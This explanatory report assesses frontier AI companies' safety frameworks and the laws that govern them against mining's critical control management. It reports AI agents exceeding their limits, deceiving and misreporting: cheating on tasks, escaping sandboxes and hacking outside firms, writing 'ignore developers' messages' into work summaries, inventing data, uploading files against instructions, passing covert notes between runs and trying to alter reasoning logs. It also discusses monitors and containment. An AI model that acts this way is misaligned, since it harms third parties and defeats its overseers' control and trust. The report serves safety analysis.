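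Another test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

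Averages like these can hide weaknesses concentrated in a few scenarios. A model would also score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company deciding what to let an agent do would find the rate for each scenario much more useful than the average.

The tracker is close to the public counts of precursor events that Hopkins wants from mining companies. It also lets readers compare companies, because one organisation applies the same test to all of them. But Gray Swan tests each model when it comes out, so if a company loosened its classifier or exempted a large customer three months later, the published score would stay the same until somebody ran the test again.

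## How much of the method do AI companies and laws already use?

The leading AI companies already do much of CCM's planning under other names. They list dangers, test models for dangerous abilities and describe safeguards. But their published frameworks mostly lack a measurable standard for each important safeguard and a rule for what happens when a safeguard doesn't meet it.

Three frameworks are natural comparisons for CCM. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, from July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from April. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), that was still the newest edition in late September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI was still applying it to new models in September 2026.

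| CCM step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the process | Published policy with regular reports | Published framework with an advisory group | Published framework with a yearly review |
| 2. Identify events | Capability or usage thresholds, plus threat models | Capability thresholds, each with an associated harm | Capability levels drawn from scenarios |
| 3. Identify controls | Safeguards listed for each threshold | Illustrative safeguards and security controls | Examples of safeguards, chosen case by case |
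| 4. Select the critical controls | No | No | No |
| 5. Define performance | Classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones | A "High" standard, without a failure rate | Security levels; otherwise "acceptable" remaining risk |
| 6. Assign accountability | One officer for the whole policy | Advisory group, leadership and a board committee | An unnamed "governance function" |
| 7. Adapt to the site | Different access for trusted users | Different rules for internal and external use | Assessment depends on the scope of release |
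| 8. Verify and report | Risk Report every three to six months | Tests of each model; a pilot of outside assessments | Tests before release; reports on models |
| 9. Respond to poor performance | Reports changes; promises delays only in certain competitive situations | Halts development at "Critical" capability until it has specified safeguards | Reviews its safety case after incidents |

The table covers only what the companies publish, and any of them may keep stricter standards in private.

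### Capabilities with events attached

All three frameworks start from what a model can do, but each comes closer to naming events than a capability threshold alone does. OpenAI pairs every threshold with an "associated risk of severe harm". In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. The associated harm is more frequent terrorist attacks with such weapons, so the threshold and the harm together nearly form the kind of event statement used in mining.

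OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold.

The "measurable" test can keep a danger off the main list because the danger is hard to check. ICMM's test for critical controls has the same drawback. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of "research categories", which includes models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards.

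Anthropic's thresholds cover how people use a model as well as what it can do. One applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could therefore cross this threshold at one company but not at another, depending on the access each gives it. Anthropic's periodic reports analyse particular routes to harm, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the pathways a misaligned model could take.

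Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. In April it added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, with proportionate safeguards.

The companies are less consistent about what counts as a control. Anthropic's August report separates monitoring from "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes, code reviews and blocking classifiers, which is close to the distinction in the mining test. Google's examples of safeguards include bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. In CCM, bug bounties would count as checks on the controls rather than as controls.

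### How well a safeguard must work

Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its original ones. This commits the company to not weakening them, but a classifier could match the original and still fail against this year's attacks. Anthropic expects to prevent its models from making individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

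Google is most specific about security. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and recommends level 2+ for models that cross its weapons, hacking or manipulation thresholds. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for those that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its concrete measures. It can also accept a lower level if other companies apply that level to similar models, which encourages the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

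For safeguards against misuse, Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" it. An engineer can't tell from either phrase when a classifier has become too weak. The online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and that this makes the framework much less of a commitment.

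OpenAI has since published something much closer to a control sheet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

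The first of these measures has a stop trigger and a fixed response, and the second has a performance standard. Thirty-five seconds may be too long, since a model can issue many commands in that time. But because the limit is specific, outsiders can argue about it and engineers can test it, which would be harder with a promise to act promptly. A full control sheet would add a named owner for each measure and a schedule of drills.

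### Who is responsible and what they publish

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, approves relevant decisions about models, interprets the rules and receives reports of possible breaches. In CCM, different people own the event, the control and the check, partly so that nobody checks their own work. Anthropic partly addresses this overlap of roles by letting staff report possible breaches to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

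At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. This arrangement specifies who decides on a release, but not who must notice when a classifier stops working. Google describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" in one short paragraph that names no roles.

Anthropic makes the strongest promise to publish results. Its Risk Reports must cover how effective its safeguards are and how much risk remains. They must also include noteworthy cases where the company departed, even temporarily, from safeguards it had previously described. This requirement is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a public count of control failures, although Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy.

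The outside checks on these reports are more limited. Anthropic must get an external review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and has important parts blacked out. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this is hardly an independent check because the report is about whether Claude is safe.

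Google publishes long reports on individual models, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers capability assessments, safeguards, monitoring after launch and outside testing. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, a process for handling disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues had recommended similar arrangements for auditors.

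None of the frameworks requires a company to publish how often each safeguard fails its checks.

### Triggers based on capability

OpenAI's framework has the clearest stopping rule. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

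In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra would reach this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

OpenAI's rule triggers a halt based on how dangerous the model is, much as a mine might stop digging when the coal turns out to be gassier than expected. That is valuable, but a mine also needs a rule for when the fans fail. Under OpenAI's rule, a classifier could deteriorate for months without triggering a halt. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt.

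Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches it, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the first estimate was wrong, but it would be easy to abuse. For misuse risks, Google's rules on deployment safeguards apply only to external release, while its security rules also cover internal use and further development.

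According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has dropped the promise it made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's safety measures are weaker than theirs.

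Anthropic can still stop whenever it chooses. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But a pause left to the judgement of whoever is in charge gives less assurance than a trigger, because a future chief executive under more commercial pressure might not pause.

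### SaferAI's paired indicators

The AI proposal that comes closest to CCM is from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They then translate it into two measurable thresholds:

- A **key risk indicator** measures something that stands in for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
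- A **key control indicator** measures something that stands in for how well the safeguards work, such as how often they contain the model.

Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, which the safeguards must meet once a model reaches the risk threshold. If they can't, the company pauses development until they can.

One of their example tolerances is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other numbers below are invented to show how a pair would work.

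Suppose the risk threshold is solving 60% of the hacking tasks. Experts estimate that if a model this good had no safeguards, two groups a year would seriously try to use it against infrastructure, and each would have a 25% chance of success. That is 0.5 successful attacks a year. To keep the chance of an attack at about 10%, the company can allow about 0.1 a year:

Share of attackers the safeguards must stop = 1 − (tolerated attacks ÷ expected attacks without safeguards) = 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 80%

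The control threshold is therefore 80%. Suppose the next model would give each group a 50% chance of success. Expected attacks double to one a year, and the safeguards must stop 90% of attackers. If they still stop only 80%, the yearly chance of an attack rises to about 18%. The company has to improve its safeguards, hold the model back or admit that it is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues note that any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. They add that AI companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the companies would mostly have to limit capability.

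This is more demanding than anything in the three company frameworks, and it would give a company a reason to set its standard at 80%. The weak point is the experts' estimate. If ten groups a year made the attempt instead of two, the safeguards would have to stop 96% of them, and no test of the model can show how many groups will try. Campos and colleagues would have experts identify, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. That makes the estimate more careful, but the experts still have no history of attacks to base it on.

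The control indicator is also hard to measure. If ten expert teams attacked the safeguards and eight failed, the safeguards could plausibly stop anywhere from 44% to 97% of such teams.

CCM needs less of this arithmetic because companies set each control's standard by judgement and check controls one at a time. A single figure for all the safeguards could stay above 80% even when one had stopped working completely, if the others compensated. The two methods would work well together. Companies could use SaferAI's pairs to set the overall level of protection and CCM's control sheets to identify which safeguard had fallen below its standard.

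Campos and colleagues already agree with critical control management on responsibility. They want one person to be responsible for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers, and independent auditors who can challenge them.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's Code of Practice overlaps with more of CCM than SB 53 does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample company framework based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). The framework has sections on risk identification, risk analysis, risk acceptance, model reports and the allocation of responsibility, which correspond roughly to CCM steps 2, 5, 6 and 8.

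Under the Code, a company sets measurable levels of risk in advance, explains which it would accept, and does not go ahead with a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. Its safeguards must withstand attacks. Executives who also run activities such as research or product development are responsible for managing the risks, and they delegate parts of this responsibility to operational managers. This is very close to ICMM's advice that line managers should own controls. The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents, including any theft of model weights, which they must report within five days of learning about it.

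California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

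| | SaferAI | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names events | Yes, as step-by-step scenarios | Yes, as scenarios for each risk | Defines catastrophic risk; companies work out the routes |
| Standard for each safeguard | A threshold for safeguards, paired with a level of danger | Safeguards must withstand attack; no number | Companies describe their own |
| Named owner | One person per risk | Executives and operational managers | Companies describe their governance |
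| Reports results | Independent audit | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Public summaries of risk assessments |
| Stop trigger | Hold development if safeguards miss the threshold | Don't proceed if the company finds the risk unacceptable | None |

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

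So far California has limited means of verifying what AI companies say about their safety measures. Officials can check whether a company has published its framework and compare its statements with incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts. But the law doesn't require outside audits, and nobody from the state routinely tests a classifier the way a mine inspector in New South Wales tests an emergency stop. Carnegie concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so they may face the same problem.

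Carnegie also treats the right level of detail in company frameworks as an open question, one that matters a great deal for CCM. If a company publishes a standard of 95% and its classifier blocks only 94%, it has broken its own framework and could face a penalty. It would be almost impossible to prove a violation if the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards". SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. California could reduce this problem by treating a missed standard as a violation only if the company failed to report it or to carry out the response it had promised.

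### The argument over flexibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argued in 2025 that company frameworks fall below the norms of mature safety fields. Campos and colleagues similarly found that year that the frameworks departed from ordinary risk management without a clear justification, set no well-defined risk tolerance and had no systematic way to identify risks. They compared the frameworks with aviation, where American regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

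Some of this is now out of date. Google has added a process for deciding whether to accept a risk, Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk that remains after its safeguards, and OpenAI is letting outsiders examine its monitoring. But the central criticism still holds, because none of the three states the probability of catastrophe it would tolerate.

The companies have serious reasons for keeping their rules loose. Anthropic used to list controls for future capability levels, but found the lists "overly rigid". It also found that a fixed three-month testing schedule led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Google notes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments often involve subjective judgement.

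These are good reasons not to specify safeguards yet for a model that won't exist for two years, but much weaker reasons to have no standard for a classifier that is running today. CCM lets a company change a standard whenever it learns something, as long as one is always in place.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Mining has no close equivalent, because a mine that stops work does not make the neighbouring mine more dangerous. Google similarly argues that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

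This is a fairly strong argument against promising to stop developing models for a year, but a weak one against taking one product offline for two days to repair a classifier. The CCM stop trigger mostly concerns short stops like the two-day repair, and in their arguments the companies don't explain why they couldn't commit to those.

### Which steps would be new

A company like Anthropic or OpenAI could complete steps 1 and 2 mostly by renaming existing work. Its staff would turn thresholds and threat models into event statements, which might take a few weeks. Step 7 is also largely in place, since all three companies already adjust their safeguards based on who will use a model and how.

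Steps 3, 6 and 8 would be partly new to the companies. For step 3, they have long lists of safeguards, but would have to link each safeguard to a cause and remove tests from the list. For step 6, they have people who approve releases, but would have to add an owner for each critical control and a separate one for each check. For step 8, they publish reports on models every few months, but would also need to report each control's results in between.

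Step 4 and most of step 5 would be new for all of them. OpenAI's 35-second limit shows that a company can set and publish an exact standard for a safeguard, though standards for classifiers would be harder to set.

Step 9 would change the companies' behaviour most, because they would have to carry out a response chosen in advance whenever a safeguard failed. Under their current frameworks, they would mostly judge after the failure whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

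## Have AI safeguards and commitments held up over time?

A company's protection against a catastrophe can weaken when the company loosens a written standard, or when a safeguard stops working or somebody turns it off. It can also fail when a model or a safeguard crosses a threshold that should trigger a response and the company continues working as before.

In 2026 Anthropic openly loosened its written standards and gave its reasons. Several safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to be missing, too weak or switched off, but there is little evidence that they had deteriorated over time. Both companies also stopped work or held back models, mostly because someone decided to at the time. Much of this record comes from the companies' own disclosures, so a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have a better record than either of them.

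### What Anthropic's revision removed

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), Anthropic promised to respond in stages if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. It would first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some replies or using a weaker model for the affected subject. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

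Version 3.0 replaced this text in February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; a pause in training | Delay in two competitive situations |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Evidence that safeguards work in use | Anthropic decides in advance what would show acceptable risk | Anthropic discusses effectiveness in its Risk Reports |
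| Regular review | Safeguards re-approved at least once a year | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Drills | Exercises for pausing training, security incidents involving weights, and severe jailbreaks | None listed |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Stronger safeguards depend on rivals from the start |

GovAI's review focuses on the loss of the promise to pause. For CCM, the rule about evidence matters at least as much, because a company that has defined acceptable performance in advance can't quietly lower its expectations after seeing the results.

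GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. The company's main reason for the change was that a careful developer gains little by stopping alone. Another reason was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

That incentive would exist under any stop trigger. A mine supervisor who knows that a 5% fault rate stops the fleet has a reason to find a rate below 5%. CCM addresses this by making different people responsible for the control and for checking it, and Anthropic could have tried something similar before giving up the promise.

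The timing of the revision was awkward. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out the ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it was not hiding the problem.

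Anthropic then redefined the remaining threshold in April and again in July. In version 3.4, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, because the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, and nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or avoiding a good one, particularly when its models are getting close to the threshold.

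Anthropic had once before loosened a rule after failing to meet it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic responded by tracking those gaps. CCM allows both kinds of response, but only the second corrects the fault the review found.

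The promise to pause was always weaker than many people believed. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also let it do so if any rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. GovAI doubts that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance prefers an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

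GovAI is right about honesty, but Anthropic could have replaced the promise with a narrower promise to take a product offline when its safeguards fall below a set level.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release has already raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

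Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the situation is real, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Announcing the change is better than making it silently. But if OpenAI's classifier blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% and still meet the last condition. The main limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

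Open-weight models, which anyone can run without classifiers, make this situation quite likely. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause so far.

### Safeguards missing from internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

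Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards, because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every request. Anthropic's old policy required tests without such safeguards for this reason. But removing them leaves the sandbox as the main barrier, so it has to meet a higher standard than usual. Monitoring doesn't interfere with the test in the same way, so testers have much less excuse for leaving it off.

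Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, argue that the problem is wider. At a briefing in September, Chan said that models inside the companies may not have gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name a specific case.

The companies' statements support Chan's view of these tests. They give less information about how often employees use unprotected models for ordinary work. A company could show this by using software to measure the share of its internal use that runs with each safeguard on, and publishing the results.

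OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them as follows. The right-hand column lists a suggested control for each case; these suggestions do not come from OpenAI.

| What the models did | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries of their own work (27 summaries) | A filter on the summaries |
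| Aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training | No simple barrier |
| Searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up earnings data | Limits on which sites and accounts the model can use |
| Uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user | A block on uploads |
| Exchanged messages through an internal software store during training runs that should have been separate | No shared place where the model can write |
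| Uploaded a workbook so that other agents could fetch it, despite an instruction to use only local files | A block on uploads |

Four of the six incidents involved a model accessing or writing to a location it didn't need for its task. Ordinary access limits could have stopped these, and many security experts say the same about many of the recent incidents. The agents were told to use only local files, but nothing stopped them from breaking that rule.

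Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. If so, most of these failures came from poorly designed or missing controls. Checking the existing controls more often would not have helped much, but a bowtie diagram for unauthorised action might have, because it would have shown which causes had no preventive control.

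### The SB 53 allegations

SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules over several models.

In February, Midas accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards that Midas believed its high hacking ability required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him, according to Fortune. Midas also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model was unable to work independently, because a less advanced predecessor already led the rankings for autonomous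 work.

A performance standard should be clear enough for an outsider to apply before the release. When it isn't, the company usually gets to interpret it. Under Anthropic's old policy, its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer would decide what an ambiguous passage meant.

Midas's September allegation is simpler. In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI's published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. Midas counts at least three violations this year.

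OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, so it had not ignored the danger.

This answer is only partly convincing. OpenAI describes the newer document as focused on regulatory obligations, which makes it the obvious one to hold the company to under SB 53. Midas also points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and then the dispute would be over whether it had to publish them. These are allegations by a watchdog, and the state has not yet made any such findings.

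Even if California agreed with Midas, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. That is 0.6% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the law's main duties begin, and OpenAI's revenue is much higher.

Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. With two sets of rules, staff can more easily follow one and forget the other. A single control sheet for each safeguard would reduce that problem if both documents referred to it.

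### What made the companies stop

Both companies have interrupted their work at some cost to themselves.

| What the company did | What prompted it | Preset rule or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused work on Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Mostly a preset rule |
| OpenAI paused training again, September 2026 | Another escape from a sandbox | Unclear, probably judgement |
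| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | An internal standard, but not a public one |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November 2026 | A wish to improve security and alignment | Judgement |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, November 2026 | Misuse filters that needed improvement | Judgement |

Accounts of the August pause differ. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) dates it to 7 August and says OpenAI moved Astra into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) says OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, after researchers rated Astra Critical. Voss adds that some business customers lost access mid-task.

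The basic claim is probably true, because Gioino also counts two training pauses within three months. But Voss does not provide enough evidence for the details about the Critical rating and customers being cut off. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until September, and it is unclear why pausing an unreleased model would cut off customers.

Of these cases, the one in August comes closest to having a preset trigger. OpenAI's framework already required a halt at Critical capability, but OpenAI still had to decide that being unable to rule out that capability was enough reason to halt. It also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to continue, and it released the model about a month later.

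OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence that a failed test can stop a product. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But without seeing the standards, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the passing mark before or after the tests.

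Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement when they delayed training and paused releases in November. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the training delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. The current policy allows such pauses, since Anthropic added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments don't cover. The pause in releases is due to end when the misuse filters improve. To make this a performance standard, Anthropic would have to specify in advance how much they must improve.

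So judgement can work, and the companies deserve some credit for that. But the public mostly hears about it when somebody decides to stop. If managers saw similar warnings at other times and carried on, there may be no record of it. With a preset trigger, a company could publish how often it crossed the trigger and how often it stopped, and any difference would be obvious.

No company in these cases withdrew a public product because a safeguard had fallen below a published level, which is mainly what CCM's stop triggers are for.

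### Checking again after every release

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's old policy required the company to review its safeguards at least once a year. A company that reviewed its safeguards only each May could make three such releases before the next review.

Each new model can make earlier classifier checks out of date, and a new tool can open a route that nobody has tested.

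A safeguard can also become inadequate without anyone changing it. Methane burns the same way every year, so a good control in a mine stays good as long as people maintain it, but an AI sandbox has to contain a hazard that grows. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that one model finds in one run out of 1,000. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 10%. If the next model finds the flaw in one run out of 20, that chance rises to over 99%, even though an inspector would find the sandbox unchanged. This probably describes much of what went wrong in 2026 better than drift does.

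Tests before release don't catch everything either. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI says it paused internal access to one such model after it misbehaved in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then added safeguards and restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

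One of those deserved more concern, because when its commands kept hanging, the model tried to shut down every process it was allowed to on that part of the system. This did no harm only because the command happened to time out, not because a control stopped it.

After each release, a company should therefore repeat its old tests, add tests for the model's new capabilities, and recheck the access limits before the model goes into wide use. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it only to publish a discussion of how the model affects the latest Risk Report. Anthropic could write that discussion without retesting any safeguards.

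### What incident reports could add

OpenAI's disclosures followed outside pressure. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It published the rules 11 days later, along with the six cases.

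Under the new process, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it requires a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and other organisations, will take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing even when it isn't sure that an incident matters.

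This covers far more than SB 53, under which most kinds of incident count only after somebody has been hurt. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting. However, a publishing deadline does not shorten the time it takes to notice an incident. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases to October, about 11 months before the public heard of it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both are right, at least one case went unnoticed for more than four months.

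If companies reported incidents promptly, the industry could build the accident history it lacks. Gioino writes that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in. That looks like a precursor event, and another company that read about it in the spring could have checked its own shared storage. To be useful, a report has to cover which control should have prevented the event, whether that control was on, and how the company found out about the event.

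The evidence may be unreliable. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". A company therefore needs logs that its models can't edit.

The number of reported incidents will probably rise next year even if the models become safer, because OpenAI has just made it easier to report them. The 27 affected summaries are also hard to interpret, because they could be 27 out of a thousand or ten million. Companies would need to publish the number of checks along with the number of failures.

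## Would another safety method suit frontier AI better?

Most of the failures OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from controls that were missing or badly designed. CCM is better at keeping known controls working than at finding missing ones, so a company that used it alone could easily have the same gaps. Three well-known methods from other industries cover different parts of the problem. None would replace CCM, because each relies on somebody checking that the controls still work, but at least one would probably find gaps that a bowtie diagram misses.

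The theft of a dangerous model's weights shows how they differ.

| Method | What the company would have to work out about the theft |
|---|---|
| Critical control management | Which few controls keep the weights in, how well each must work, and whether each passed its latest checks |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Who or what gives orders that affect the weights, and how each order could lead to a theft |
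| Safety case | Why anyone should believe the risk of theft is low enough, and what would prove them wrong |
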